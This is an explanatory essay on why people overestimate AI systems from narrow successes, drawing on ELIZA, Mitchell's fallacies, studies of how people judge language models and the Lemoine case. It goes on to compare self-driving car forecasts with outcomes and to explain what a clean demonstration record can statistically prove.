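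Today's chatbots answer the frisbee questions easily, and image software can outline every object in a photo, so machines aren't bound to lack the abilities in Brooks's examples. But developers had to build different systems to get those abilities, which shows that the caption was poor evidence of them.

### ELIZA

In the mid-1960s Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, wrote ELIZA, a program that conversed with people in typed text. Its best-known script, DOCTOR, imitated a psychotherapist. The program looked for keywords in the user's text, swapped words such as "my" and "your", and returned much of the user's sentence as a question or an invitation to continue. It had almost no information about the world, but the role hid this well because a therapist can ask questions without revealing any knowledge.

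Weizenbaum reported in 1966 that some people were "very hard to convince" that ELIZA was not human, according to Smithsonian Magazine. His secretary had watched him work on the program for months and surely knew what it was, but after a few exchanges with it she asked him to leave the room. The Eliza Archaeology project's *Weizenbaum's Secretary* (2024) reproduces his account of being startled by how quickly people became emotionally involved with the program. He later wrote that short exposure to a simple program could cause "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people".

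People now call this reaction the ELIZA effect. The secretary's request for privacy is weaker evidence for it than its fame suggests, because people also want privacy when they write in a diary, and nobody thinks the diary understands them. She may have treated the program as a person without believing it was one, and only the belief would lead to bad forecasts. The people who could not be convinced are better evidence, though Weizenbaum's remark about them is only an anecdote.

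### Mitchell's four fallacies

In *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021), Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, tried to explain why experts as well as the public make this kind of mistake. She described four fallacies, most of which other critics had noticed decades earlier.

One reason is that people assume narrow intelligence is on a continuum with general intelligence. Commentators and companies have described the chess computer Deep Blue, IBM's question-answering system Watson and the language model GPT-3 as steps towards something much more general. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus called this kind of reasoning the first-step fallacy, borrowing the term from the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel. It assumes that researchers are already on a path that leads to AI, so every improvement counts as progress towards it. Dreyfus's brother Stuart, an engineer, compared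 this to saying that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon.

*Review of "Why AI is Harder Than We Think"*, a reply to Mitchell, accepts that the first-step fallacy is real but argues that narrow successes often carry over to other tasks. DeepMind went quickly from AlphaGo, which played Go, to MuZero, which also learned chess and Atari video games. The review also argues that GPT-3 was already far more general than a chess program.

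This disagreement is about whether the method behind the first success also works on other tasks. Searching through possible moves worked for many games, but it didn't lead to a program that could hold a conversation. Training large models on text has since produced systems that translate, write code and solve mathematics problems. The monkey analogy therefore fits chess programs better than language models, although nobody has shown that the same training will eventually cover everything people do.

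**People often assume that the tasks they find easy or hard are also easy or hard for computers.** The roboticist Hans Moravec observed that it is comparatively easy to make computers perform like adults on intelligence tests or at checkers, but difficult or impossible to give them the perception and mobility of a one-year-old. This is known as Moravec's paradox. His explanation was that our ancestors had about a billion years to evolve the ability to sense and move, while deliberate reasoning is recent and depends on those older skills. We use the older skills without effort or awareness, so we don't notice how complicated they are.

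People who judge a task's difficulty by how hard it feels will be too impressed when a machine does something people find hard. DeepMind's researchers called Go one of "the most challenging of domains", but Mitchell points out that charades was far beyond any AI of the time. In 2016 the AI researcher Andrew Ng wrote that AI could probably automate, now or soon, any mental task that a typical person can do with less than a second of thought. Mitchell thought this vastly underestimated how much people do unconsciously in one second.

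The review agrees with Moravec but says that modern researchers already take his lesson into account. However, the experts who expected machines to match people at folding laundry by about 2021 apparently overlooked it. The paradox is also little help in predicting how long a gap will last, as AI systems' rapid gains on the ARC-AGI-3 puzzles in 2026 showed.

The computer scientist Drew McDermott coined the term "wishful mnemonics" in *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity* (1976), a critique of his own field, to describe programmers naming parts of their programs after the abilities they hoped to produce. If a researcher calls the main loop of a program UNDERSTAND, McDermott wrote, he "may mislead a lot of people, most prominently himself". McDermott said the researcher should instead call it G0034 and see whether he can still convince anyone that it implements some part of understanding.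 *Truly Part of You*, on the site Read the Sequences, gives another of McDermott's examples. A program might store the fact that happiness is a STATE-OF-MIND, which sounds like knowledge of psychology. If STATE-OF-MIND is renamed G1073, the stored fact plainly gives the program almost no information.

Mitchell found the same problem in the names of tests. When programs scored higher than paid crowd workers on benchmarks with "reading comprehension" or "language understanding" in their names, news outlets claimed that computers read better than people. The tests measured narrow versions of these skills, and programs could do well on many of the benchmarks by exploiting statistical patterns in the questions.

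The review blames poor journalism more than researchers' vocabulary. It argues that a phrase like "AlphaGo's goal" is harmless among specialists because they can replace it with a precise technical description. But McDermott was warning about specialists, who often didn't make that replacement even though they were best able to.

McDermott's test removes only the evidence that comes from a program's name. If a program renamed G0034 finds and repairs a fault in software it has never seen, it has still repaired the fault. Current language models show a good deal of ability even without their names, unlike the programs McDermott criticised, which showed little.

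Mitchell argues that most AI research is based on the assumption that intelligence is all in the brain and can exist apart from a body, emotions and culture. If so, human-level AI would need only the right software and as much computing power as the brain has. She cites evidence that the brain structures used for thinking are closely linked to those used for sensing and moving, and that many abstract concepts draw on bodily experience. She therefore doubts that a machine could be "superintelligent" without humanlike common sense.

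The review criticizes this argument most strongly. It argues that even if the body multiplied the brain's computing power by 100, developers could compensate with more computers, and that even if human reasoning is bound up with emotion, that doesn't mean all reasoning must be. *Foundations of Intelligence in Natural and Artificial Systems* (2021), a report on a workshop where Mitchell presented her fallacies, replies that it would be too hasty to treat such traits as quirks of human design, since any generally intelligent system might need them to some degree.

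Since 2021, systems without bodies have become very good at programming and mathematics, which counts against the strongest version of Mitchell's claim. It doesn't refute a weaker version, on which some kinds of common sense depend on experience of acting in the world. The review also argues that Mitchell, like overoptimistic observers, anthropomorphises. Both assume that abilities occur together in machines as they do in people. The observers see one human ability in a machine and expect the rest to follow, while Mitchell sees that some human traits are missing and expects that others can't develop without them.

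### Experiments on how people judge language models

Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, measured this inference directly. Participants estimated how likely an unnamed language model was to answer a question correctly, then saw how it had answered a different question and could change their estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 such judgments on questions from 79 tasks, ranging from law and mathematics to logic puzzles.

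People generalised selectively. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, seeing one answer didn't change their estimate for the other, so the researchers had to search for pairs that did, such as two questions about related sciences. People also reacted more to failure than to success. A statistical model trained on the judgments predicted a 46% chance that people would change their estimate after a wrong answer, and a 32% chance after a right one. This is some evidence against the idea that one success is enough to convince people of general competence, although a multiple-choice answer is much less impressive than a victory at Go.

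People generalized from a language model's successes as they would from a person's. Llama-2 70B, for example, calculated an economic quantity correctly and then failed a simple arithmetic question. It also kept track of players swapping positions in one football puzzle but failed another with almost the same wording. In both cases, people who had seen the first answer became more confident that the model would get the second right.

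A more capable model can do more harm if it encourages this kind of mistake. Vafa and his colleagues imagine one model that can do only arithmetic, and another that can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus. A user correctly concludes that the first model is good only for arithmetic. After seeing the second succeed at multivariable calculus, she uses it for all her mathematics. If she has 100 questions of each kind, the first model gives her 100 right answers and no wrong ones, while the second gives her 200 right answers and 100 wrong ones. The second model is worse for her only if a wrong answer harms her more than a right answer helps her.

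The researchers tested this by scoring eight language models on how well people's expectations matched what each model got right and wrong. When right and wrong answers had equal weight, GPT-4 scored best, at 0.57, and the much smaller Alpaca scored worst, at 0.47. The researchers then weighted errors more heavily, to represent a user who needs to be 99% sure of an answer before relying on it. With this weighting, GPT-4 scored worst, at 0.379, and Alpaca scored best, at 0.392.

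That reversal appears in the data, but it is small. Because errors are weighted so heavily, the score depends almost entirely on how much confidence people place in a model on questions it gets wrong. The scores imply that this confidence was a little over 60% for both models. The experiment also used a statistical model to estimate what people would believe after seeing one answer, whereas users who work with a system for months may learn where it fails. The finding supports the claim that people are badly overconfident about the questions a model gets wrong, but it only weakly supports the claim that better models make this worse.

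Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, examined whether exams written for people can also test understanding in language models. These exams work on people because people misunderstand things in predictable ways. Someone who thinks the lines of a haiku have 5, 8 and 5 syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so a few questions are enough to expose the error. The researchers call a set of questions a keystone if nobody who misunderstands the concept in a human way could answer all of them correctly. A language model has "potemkin understanding" if it answers the keystone questions correctly but still misinterprets the concept in a way no person would. The name comes from Potemkin villages, façades built to look like real settlements.

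For their keystone, they asked seven language models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, and 94.2% of the definitions were correct. They then had the models use the concepts they had defined correctly. The models failed 40% of the time, both when producing an example and when editing one. When asked whether something was an example, they were wrong about 27% of the time (a failure rate of 0.55 on a scale where 1 means guessing). GPT-4o, for instance, correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, wrote lines that didn't follow it, and then recognised that the words didn't rhyme.

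The comparison with people is the weak part of this study. Many students can recite a definition and then misapply it, and the researchers say that we might not trust a student who defines the quadratic formula until we see her use it. So they required models to pass several practical questions as well as the definition, and found that this improved performance on further questions only modestly. But they didn't give the tasks to people, and relied instead on examples of errors that, in their judgment, nobody who understood the concept would make. Without human scores, we can't tell how much larger the gap between defining and using a concept is in models than in people.

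The study also included some early "reasoning" models, which work through a problem before answering. In one test, a model gave an example of a concept and later judged whether its own example was correct. GPT-4o contradicted itself about 32% of the time, and o3-mini, a reasoning model, less than 2%. In a broader test, models wrote new questions on topics where they had just answered correctly, answered them, and graded the answers. o3-mini's consistency did not carry over to this test, where it contradicted itself about a third of the time, though the second figure also includes ordinary mistakes in answering or grading.

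The models in both studies are now several generations old. Newer ones probably make fewer of these errors, so the failure rates shouldn't be applied to them. The argument about exams applies to any system whose mistakes are unlike a person's, so it doesn't depend on the rates.

### Experts make the same mistake

Blake Lemoine was a software engineer who worked on responsible AI at Google. In 2021 he began testing LaMDA, the company's conversational language model, for hateful language, and he came to believe that it was a sentient person. He told the Washington Post in June 2022 that if he hadn't known what it was, he would have taken it for a child of seven or eight who happened to know physics. Google put him on leave and dismissed him that July. Sentience is different from competence, but Lemoine inferred it the way people infer competence, from conversation that would have been convincing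 in a person.

A Google spokesman said that the company's ethicists and technologists had reviewed the claim and that the evidence did not support it. He argued that such systems imitate exchanges found in millions of sentences and can talk about any fantastical topic. As in the accounting example, the talk is weak evidence of a humanlike mind, because a program trained on human conversation would talk about its fears and wishes whether or not it had any. Margaret Mitchell, a former co-leader of Google's AI ethics team (not the Mitchell of the four fallacies), read a shortened version of Lemoine's document and saw a computer program, not a person.

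Lemoine had also asked leading questions. In the conversation he published, he told LaMDA he assumed it would like more people at Google to know it was sentient, and asked if that was true. When the Post's reporter asked LaMDA whether it thought of itself as a person, the answer was no. Lemoine said this was because she had never treated it like a person, so it had told her what she wanted to hear. His explanation is a good one for the answers he got as well.

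These arguments show that Lemoine's evidence was poor, but they don't rule out that LaMDA had feelings. His case also shows that technical knowledge is not enough to prevent the mistake, though it may still help, since the colleagues who reviewed his claim had similar knowledge and rejected it.

Another weakness of AI experts may be that they usually know little about the jobs they expect AI to take over. AI as Normal Technology's *Why are deep learning technologists so overconfident?* argues that people who don't work in a profession or understand its nuances are badly placed to predict how automation will affect it. Outsiders can mistake the part of a profession that exams test for the whole of it. The essay also gives the best reason for AI researchers' confidence, which is that systems for speech recognition, chess and Go improved when developers stopped relying on specialists' knowledge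 and used more data and computing power. But developers can build a good speech recogniser without linguists and still need doctors to explain what a doctor's job involves.

### The case for inferring breadth

For language models, however, success at one task does help predict success at others. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto compared dozens of publicly available models in *Observational Scaling Laws* (2024), on benchmarks covering general knowledge, common sense, mathematics and programming. A single underlying dimension accounted for nearly 80% of the variation in scores. Psychologists usually put the corresponding figure for people at 40% to 50%. The comparison is not quite fair, because the models ranged from very small to very large and a wider range produces stronger correlations. Still, someone who hears that a new language model is the best yet at mathematics can reasonably bet that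 it is also unusually good at programming.

However, correlations measure how similarly models rank on two tasks, not how well they do on either. Suppose three models score 60%, 70% and 80% on a law exam, and can handle 2%, 4% and 6% of real legal cases without help. The correlation is perfect, so an investor who knows the exam scores can correctly predict which model handles the most cases. But if she concludes that the third model can handle 80% of them, she is wrong by 74 percentage points.

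Observers also make the opposite error of denying that a machine has an ability it has already shown. This is often called the AI effect, and the computer scientist Larry Tesler summed it up by saying that intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet. Some experimental evidence supports it. In *The AI Effect* (2023), Santoro and Monin found that people who had read about advances in AI rated distinctively human attributes as more essential to being human than people who hadn't.

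Changing one's mind about what a test shows can be reasonable. Many people once thought that excellent chess required general intelligence. Deep Blue showed that it didn't, so they were right to stop treating chess as evidence of general intelligence. But it would have been a mistake to deny that Deep Blue played chess well, or to demand more of a machine than of a person before crediting it with the same skill.

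Some prominent sceptics have gone too far in this direction. Papert (1968), in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, attributes to Dreyfus the argument that a computer-controlled robot arm would probably be too slow for ping-pong. In 2024 a robot arm built by Google DeepMind won 13 of 29 matches against people of varying skill. Brooks, in *Rodney Brooks' Three Laws of Artificial Intelligence*, says that observers' estimates of an AI system's general competence are usually "wildly overinflated", and also that language models "cannot reason at all". The second claim doesn't follow from the first. Brooks argues that the models don't do what people do when they reason, which may be true. But if a model reliably solves unfamiliar mathematics problems, a forecaster who assumes it can't reason will underestimate what it can do next.

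### When the inference is sound

One success is good evidence of a wider ability when systems that lack the ability would rarely have succeeded. We know from long experience whether this is true of people, but somebody has to check it for machines. The best evidence is how earlier systems with similar scores did on the wider task. In the law example, an investor who knew that a model scoring 80% on the exam handled 6% of cases could make a sensible guess about a model scoring 85%. The guess would be less reliable if the new model's developers had trained it on similar exams or built it very differently.

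The inference is also safer the closer the new task is to the old one. Mancoridis and colleagues note that if a model gets 95% on a random sample of exam questions, it should get about 95% on another sample from the same source, whether or not it understands anything. A model that passes the bar exam will probably pass next year's. It will probably also answer many clients' questions well, because they resemble exam questions, though clients leave out facts that an examiner would include. But practising law also requires abilities that the bar exam doesn't test, because examiners assume that candidates have them.

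## What did developers of self-driving cars expect, and what happened?

Developers' expectations for self-driving cars are unusually easy to compare with results, because companies promised specific services by specific years and anyone can check whether the cars are on the road. The comparison still depends on what counts as self-driving, since a car may manage some streets with some help long before it can replace a human driver everywhere.

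### The levels of driving automation

SAE International, a standards body for vehicle engineers, divides driving automation into six levels. At level 0, a person does all the driving, though the car may give warnings or brake in an emergency. A level 1 car controls either its steering or its speed. A level 2 car controls both, but the driver has to watch the road constantly. A level 3 car drives itself in certain conditions, such as slow motorway traffic, and the driver has to take over when the car signals. A level 4 car never needs anyone in it to take over, but it drives itself only in certain areas or weather. A level 5 car has no such limits. According to *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026), no company had claimed to reach level 5 by January 2026.

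The levels describe how the driver and the car share the work, not how well the car drives. A level 2 car might go hundreds of miles on an easy road without a correction, and a level 4 car might drive badly. An executive who promises "self-driving cars by 2020" could mean taxis on a few sunny suburban streets or a family car that goes anywhere, and these may arrive decades apart.

### Early demonstrations

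Carmakers predicted autonomous cars long before they could build them. At the 1939 World's Fair, General Motors promised them by 1960, and it promised them again at the 1964 fair, according to a history by Peter Norton that Brooks (2022) summarises in *Predictions Scorecard, 2022 January 01*.

In 1995 the "No Hands Across America" team crossed the United States to San Diego in a car that steered itself for 98.2% of the way. A person worked the pedals, so SAE would now call this level 1. John Leonard, a robotics professor at MIT, recalls the drive in Scientific American's *Hands-Off Training* and says that the missing 1.8% (about 950 feet on a ten-mile commute) was still a key challenge more than 15 years later.

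DARPA, the US military's research agency, held races for driverless vehicles between 2004 and 2007. No vehicle finished the first race, across a desert, but five finished the second a year later. In 2007, six of 11 cars completed a course through traffic in a mock city on an unused military base, at about 13 miles an hour. This was fast progress in three years, although the mock city had no pedestrians.

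Google hired many of the engineers from these races. In early 2009 its founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, challenged them to drive ten 100-mile routes in California without human intervention. The team finished the first route by December 2009 and the last in mid-2010, according to Waymo's *In the driver's seat*. Google's project became Waymo in 2016, and Waymo now says that demonstration videos are fun to make but the real challenge is scaling up to millions of safe rides.

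When Google announced its self-driving car project in October 2010, its cars had driven 140,000 miles. Fortune (2010) reported that most experts still thought autonomous vehicles were at least eight years away from the streets. *Google’ self-driving cars have racked up 140,000 driverless miles on California roads* (Tobe, 2010) attributes nearly the same estimate, "more than eight years", to Sebastian Thrun, who had started the project. Because the two sources attribute the estimate differently, it may not have been Thrun's own. It was a good estimate, since Waymo launched its first commercial service in Phoenix in 2018, with safety drivers still in the cars.

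Chris Urmson, the project's technical lead, was also fairly cautious. Asked in 2011 when the technology would reach consumers, he said that "a decade out is a safe estimate" but that it was hard to say. He had reason for doubt, because a person had to drive and map every route in advance, and the car would probably be confused if a road crew shifted the lanes by half a width. Each test car also carried two people in case it behaved strangely. Leonard admired the work but told Scientific American that he didn't know how anyone would deliver a fully autonomous vehicle.

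In 2014, after its cars had driven nearly 700,000 miles autonomously, Google's *The latest chapter for the self-driving car* said the team was "growing more optimistic" with every mile about building a vehicle that needed no human intervention. The same post said the car still had to learn more streets in Mountain View, Google's home town, before the team tried another town.

### The promises of 2015 to 2019

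In October 2015, Fortune (2015) reported that most car executives thought a commercial autonomous car was a decade or more away. Many of them soon gave earlier dates. In 2017, Brooks copied a list of industry leaders' predictions from a website about driverless cars, and he has kept publishing it with the results. One prediction on the list was that Audi would have a fully autonomous car by 2017.

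By January 2026, 18 of the 20 predictions on Brooks's list had reached their target dates. He counts none as having come true, either on time or since. In his 2022 version, 17 of 23 predictions had reached their target dates, again with no successes.

These predictions are better evidence than Keenable's list of missed deadlines, because the website collected them before anyone knew which would fail. However, the website was more likely to include bold predictions, and 18 failures at much the same problem are weaker evidence than 18 unrelated failures.

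The count of zero depends on a strict criterion. Brooks says when executives made these promises, "self-driving" meant the car would get no human help, even from a distance. Waymo doesn't meet that standard. *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* (Brooks, 2026) lists three groups of people who help its cars: agents whom passengers can call, remote staff who can tell a car to ignore a dead traffic light, and gig workers who come to close a door that a passenger left open.

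But this criterion excludes services most riders would call driverless. A Waymo car takes its passenger to her destination with nobody at the wheel. The 2021 edition of SAE's standard also accepts remote advice at level 4, as long as the software does the driving. And remote help may be rarer than Brooks thinks. He wrote in January 2026 that it was believed to happen every few miles, but Waymo reported 4.9 remote-assistance stops per 1,000 miles in California that summer, or about one every 200 miles (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*). Brooks could still be right if staff answer most requests without the car having to stop.

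A looser criterion would probably make only a few of the predictions correct. Those due before 2019 fail either way. In May of that year, Brooks (2019) wrote in *AGI Has Been Delayed* that every experimental deployment on public roads still had a safety person on board. Waymo began carrying some passengers without a driver in Chandler, Arizona, later in 2019. Its later success would count toward an executive's prediction of taxis in a limited area, but not toward a carmaker's promise to sell its own autonomous car.

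### Closures and growth

Waymo also expected to grow much faster than it did. In 2018 it agreed to buy up to 62,000 minivans from Fiat Chrysler. The agreement let Waymo buy far fewer, so the number was more a plan for success than a forecast. Regulatory filings from December 2025 suggest a fleet of only about 3,000 cars of all kinds, about one-twentieth of that maximum, according to Liberal.gr's *Waymo* (2026).

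Most of Waymo's early American rivals did worse. Uber sold its self-driving unit in December 2020 to Aurora, which Urmson had co-founded. Argo AI, which Ford and Volkswagen backed, closed in October 2022. GM's Cruise was for a time the leading service, and the first to run regularly in the centre of a major city. GM suspended it in late 2023, after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian whom another car had hit, and disbanded it in December 2024.

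Waymo's service continued to grow after these closures. It gave 50,000 paid rides a week in May 2024 and 500,000 a week in March 2026, in ten US cities. In the second quarter of 2026, its cars drove 3.9 million miles a week with no driver on board (Lambert, 2026, *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo*). On 1 September it opened in Tampa, San Diego and Denver, bringing it to 13 metropolitan areas (Herger, 2026, *4 Million Trips Per Month?*).

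Waymo is still small compared with ordinary ride-hailing. By Liberal.gr's figures, Uber provides more than a million trips an hour, so it matches Waymo's weekly total in about half an hour.

Growth has also been uneven. In California, where Waymo has to report its trips to a state regulator, it reached a record of about 357,000 rides a week in September 2026, 50% more than a year earlier. But July and August were weak, and the quarter's total was 3% below the previous quarter's. Waymo had taken its cars off freeways in May after safety incidents, and didn't start to return until the end of July. Hubbard also found that Waymo's cars drove 47.9% of their California miles that quarter without a passenger, up from 41.1%. He suggests that the fleet may have grown faster than demand, or that cars were preparing for new areas, but the data aren't enough to confirm either explanation.

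### How well did a sceptic do?

Brooks has tracked his own predictions as well as the executives'. On 1 January 2018 he published dated forecasts about self-driving cars and other technologies, and promised to review them every year until 2050. Many people thought he was very pessimistic at the time. Eight years later, he concluded that he had been a little too optimistic overall.

His most important miss was a forecast that was too pessimistic. He predicted that no major US city would have a driverless taxi service with free choice of pick-up and drop-off points before 2032, even in a restricted area. In January 2025 he wrote that Waymo had a service that "looks and feels like this" in San Francisco, eight years earlier than he had predicted. He doesn't count the forecast as wrong, because people still help the cars, and Waymo chooses where to pick him up and rarely drops him off right at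 his house. He puts it in a category he calls "hemming and hawing", for things that look like what he said would take longer but aren't what companies had promised.

From a rider's point of view, Brooks's forecast was too late by about as many years as some of the executives' forecasts were too early. His defence is a reasonable complaint about the companies, which did promise cars that needed no human help, but it is a weaker defence of his forecasting. Someone who used his date to decide whether to buy a taxi business in San Francisco would have faced competition from Waymo by 2025.

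His forecasts about the number of cities have been more accurate. He said that ten major cities would not have driverless taxis before 2025, and Waymo reached ten in early 2026. He also predicted that fewer than 50 of the 100 biggest US cities would have them before 2028. In July 2026 he relaxed the criterion for this second forecast to include services with remote operators, and said he would still be right. For him to be wrong, Waymo would have to expand from 13 metropolitan areas to about 50 by the end of 2027, which is unlikely.

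Brooks can't have relaxed the rule to flatter his record, because doing so made the 50-city forecast harder for him to win. But he did not apply the same relaxed rule to the 2032 forecast, where it would have counted against him.

The wording of Brooks's forecasts also helps him, because a forecast that something will happen "no earlier than" a given year can fail only if it happens sooner. He predicted that no freeway would have a lane reserved for driverless cars before 2021, and none did, because hardly anyone was working on the idea. To his credit, he later marked this technically correct forecast as too optimistic, and said he had wrongly assumed that others would share his view of the best way forward.

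### Musk's dates for Tesla

Musk has given perhaps more dates for autonomous driving than any other executive, and they can be compared with what happened. The three earliest forecasts in the table come from an article in The Ringer that Brooks quotes. The forecasts from July 2025 and January 2026 come from Off the Kuff's *Tesla sort of removes safety monitors from its robotaxis*, a blog post that reproduces press reports.

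| Date of forecast | What Musk predicted | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | "Complete autonomy" by 2017, and approval from regulators a year later | Tesla's software still needed a supervising driver at the start of 2022 |
| 2016 | A Tesla would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by 2017 | No Tesla had done so by May 2019 |
| 2017 | People could safely sleep in their Teslas in about two years | Sleeping at the wheel was still dangerous in 2019 |
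| 2019 | More than a million robotaxis in 2020 | There were none at the end of 2020, or of 2021 |
| July 2025 | Robotaxis for "probably" half the US population by the end of the year | Tesla had small services in Austin and the San Francisco Bay Area, with human monitors |
| October 2025 | 500 robotaxis in Austin by the end of the year | In November Musk spoke instead of doubling the fleet, to about 60 |
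| January 2026 | A "very widespread" US service by the end of 2026 | By mid-October Tesla's best week was 558,000 driverless miles, apparently most of them in Austin |

The October 2025 forecast is the hardest to excuse. In 2015 Musk could not have known how long an open research problem would take to solve, but in 2025 he was predicting the size of his own fleet in one city, less than three months ahead. Within a month he had cut the figure by almost 90%.

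But Tesla did make progress in 2026. In January it gave its first rides in Austin without a monitor in the car, although journalists noticed another Tesla following each car. In September it began carrying passengers there in the Cybercab, a two-seater with no steering wheel or pedals, according to Gândul's *Elon Musk promite să inunde un întreg oraș cu robotaxiuri fără volan*. AutoSpies' *Tesla Overtakes Waymo In Texas Robotaxi Fleet Size* reports that by 10 November Tesla had 1,302 robotaxis registered in Texas, including 573 Cybercabs, and Waymo had 1,297, though a registered car isn't necessarily in service.

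This progress shows that Brooks was also too sure. In January 2026 he wrote that Tesla was "not on a path to becoming a real service", that cars without steering wheels were years from realistic deployment, and that he wouldn't be surprised if they never came. Such cars were carrying passengers within nine months. He did have some reason for scepticism, since in July he said that Tesla's gold-painted taxis all had a human driver inside or in a car close behind.

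In October 2026 Musk said that the race with Waymo "was never a real contest". He was replying to a chart showing that Tesla had driven 438,000 miles in Austin in one week without safety monitors, compared with 406,000 for Waymo. Lambert points out that Tesla's number was for its best week ever, while Waymo's was a weekly average from April to June, the latest figure it had published. Across all cities, Waymo's average was seven times Tesla's best week. Tesla may well have been ahead in Austin, where its mileage had grown by 30% in a week. As a claim about the whole contest, Musk's remark is a clear case of overplacement.

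### Who was overconfident?

Paul Christiano (2023), an AI safety researcher, argues that there was no general wild optimism about self-driving cars. He says the evidence for it consists of company valuations, vague headlines and Elon Musk's statements. In early 2016 he began to bet, at even odds, that members of the public would be able to hail a self-driving car in ten US cities by July 2023. He made about a dozen of these bets, all of which he lost, and found them easy to make because nearly everyone disagreed with him. Three of the people he talked to worked on self-driving cars, and they thought a 50% chance seemed crazily high.

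His testimony is useful because he had money at stake and was admitting a mistake. But three insiders are too small and informal a sample to represent an industry, and people who agreed with him had no reason to bet against him. His testimony also doesn't explain away the predictions of the executives who ran the companies and named specific years. The most likely interpretation is that many engineers were doubtful in 2016 while their bosses, or their bosses' competitors, were making promises.

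In April 2016 Christiano put the chance of ten cities at 60%, which gives him a Brier score of 0.36 on that question, while a sceptic who said 10% would have scored 0.01. He now thinks he should have said 30% or 40%, but that 10% would have been about as unreasonable as 60%, because the timing depended on events such as the pandemic that could have gone differently. One outcome isn't enough to show which probability was right. Ten cities took until 2026, almost three years past his deadline, which is evidence for a number lower than 60%. But the field might have looked different if Cruise, which was expanding to several cities in the summer of 2023, had not collapsed a few months later.

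Christiano learned from the miss. In July 2023 he guessed that ten of the 50 largest US cities would have such a service by about the beginning of 2026, but warned that he knew nothing about the field beyond public announcements. Waymo was in ten cities by March 2026. One of them, Orlando, isn't among the 50 largest, but his guess was off by months rather than years.

Urmson's forecasts are harder to score because he was answering different questions. In 2019 he said that driverless cars would join the roads over "the next 30 to 50 years". Brooks took this as an expert's date for level 5, and argued that if driving was so far off, human-level AI must be further. But Urmson also expected the first small services much sooner, and both of his near-term forecasts were right. He told Recode (2017) that fleets would be on some roads within five years, though they wouldn't take over completely for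 at least 30. In 2019 he expected a few hundred or a few thousand vehicles within five years, according to Slashdot's *How Close Are We to Self-Driving Cars, Really?*.

Urmson's more ambitious predictions were less accurate. While he led Google's project, he hoped that driverless cars would be so common by 2020 that his son would never need a driving licence. In a 2019 interview, he expected "tens of thousands of these vehicles" within five years. Waymo, the largest operator in the country, had about 1,500 in May 2025. By 2019 Urmson was running Aurora, so he was both an engineer and an executive with something to sell, and it would be too simple to class him as only one of these.

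The people closest to the engineering seem on the whole to have been more cautious than the executives of 2017. The 2010 estimate of "more than eight years", Urmson's estimate of a decade and the doubts of Christiano's insiders were all sensible views about when self-driving cars would first be deployed, as was the view of most car executives in 2015. By 2017, though, many executives were publicly naming dates only a few years away. On Brooks's list, even companies that had their own engineers to ask missed those dates.

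Investors' expectations are difficult to judge because a share price doesn't show when they expect a company to succeed. At the end of 2025 Waymo had revenue of about $350 million a year and was considering a stock-market listing at around $100 billion. An investor who thought it would be worth $500 billion if it succeeded and nothing if it failed could pay that price while giving it only slightly more than a 20% chance of success. Tesla's shareholders have also tolerated missed dates. The RBC analyst Tom Narayan describes them as "not that concerned as long as we're moving in the right direction" (Jacobs, *Tesla's robotaxi vision faces a reality check from Waymo's head start*).

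## Why does a successful demonstration say little about reliability?

Around 2014 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy rode through Palo Alto in one of Google's self-driving cars. The drive was perfect, and he thought the technology was very close. He led Tesla's self-driving software from 2017 to 2022. In October 2025 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that self-driving was still nowhere near done.

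A demonstration shows a system under conditions its makers chose. Reliability is how often the system succeeds in real use without human rescue. Karpathy's ride may have been genuine and still have misled him. A car that needs rescuing on one trip in 20 drives perfectly on the other 19, but nobody could run a driverless taxi service with it.

### What a clean record can prove

Suppose a car has the same small chance p of failing in every mile, and that a failure in one mile has no bearing on the next. Its chance of driving n miles without failing is then (1 − p)ⁿ. Statisticians usually ask which failure rate is so high that a record this clean would turn up only 5% of the time. This rate is the 95% upper bound, and it solves the equation

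(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so the bound is p ≈ 3/n.

Driving 1,000 miles without a failure therefore rules out only failure rates above 3 per 1,000 miles, or one every 333 miles. A car that failed every 400 miles on average would still do this about 8% of the time.

This shortcut is known as the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommended it to surgeons in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995). Some surgeons were claiming that their new keyhole operations had no deaths or complications. A surgeon who has done 100 such operations without a death has shown only that the death rate is probably below 3%.

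Serious car crashes are rare, so it takes a lot of driving to show that a car avoids them. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the RAND Corporation, Kalra and Paddock used the American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles as their benchmark. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars do no worse, a company would need about 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to go that far.

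Even that figure assumes no deaths. With one death, the same method requires about 435 million miles. To estimate the death rate to within 20%, the company would have to observe about 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles at the human rate. Injuries are common enough that a few million miles without one would be informative, but a real fleet is unlikely to drive that far without hurting anyone.

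A larger fleet would cover the distance in fewer years. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a contributor to a safety engineers' mailing list pointed out that 100,000 cars driving an hour a day, 250 days a year, would cover the 8.8 billion miles in 14 years instead of 400. In the spring of 2026, Waymo's cars were driving 3.9 million miles a week without a driver. At that pace, they would cover 275 million miles in about 16 months.

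So a company can collect this evidence once it has a large driverless fleet, but not while it is deciding whether to launch one, which was the decision Kalra and Paddock had in mind. In either case, miles driven on last year's software count in favour of this year's only if the update made nothing worse.

### Chosen and repeated routes

The rule of three is valid only for independent trials (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002, *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*). The trials must also take place under conditions similar to those the claim covers. Demonstrations usually meet neither requirement.

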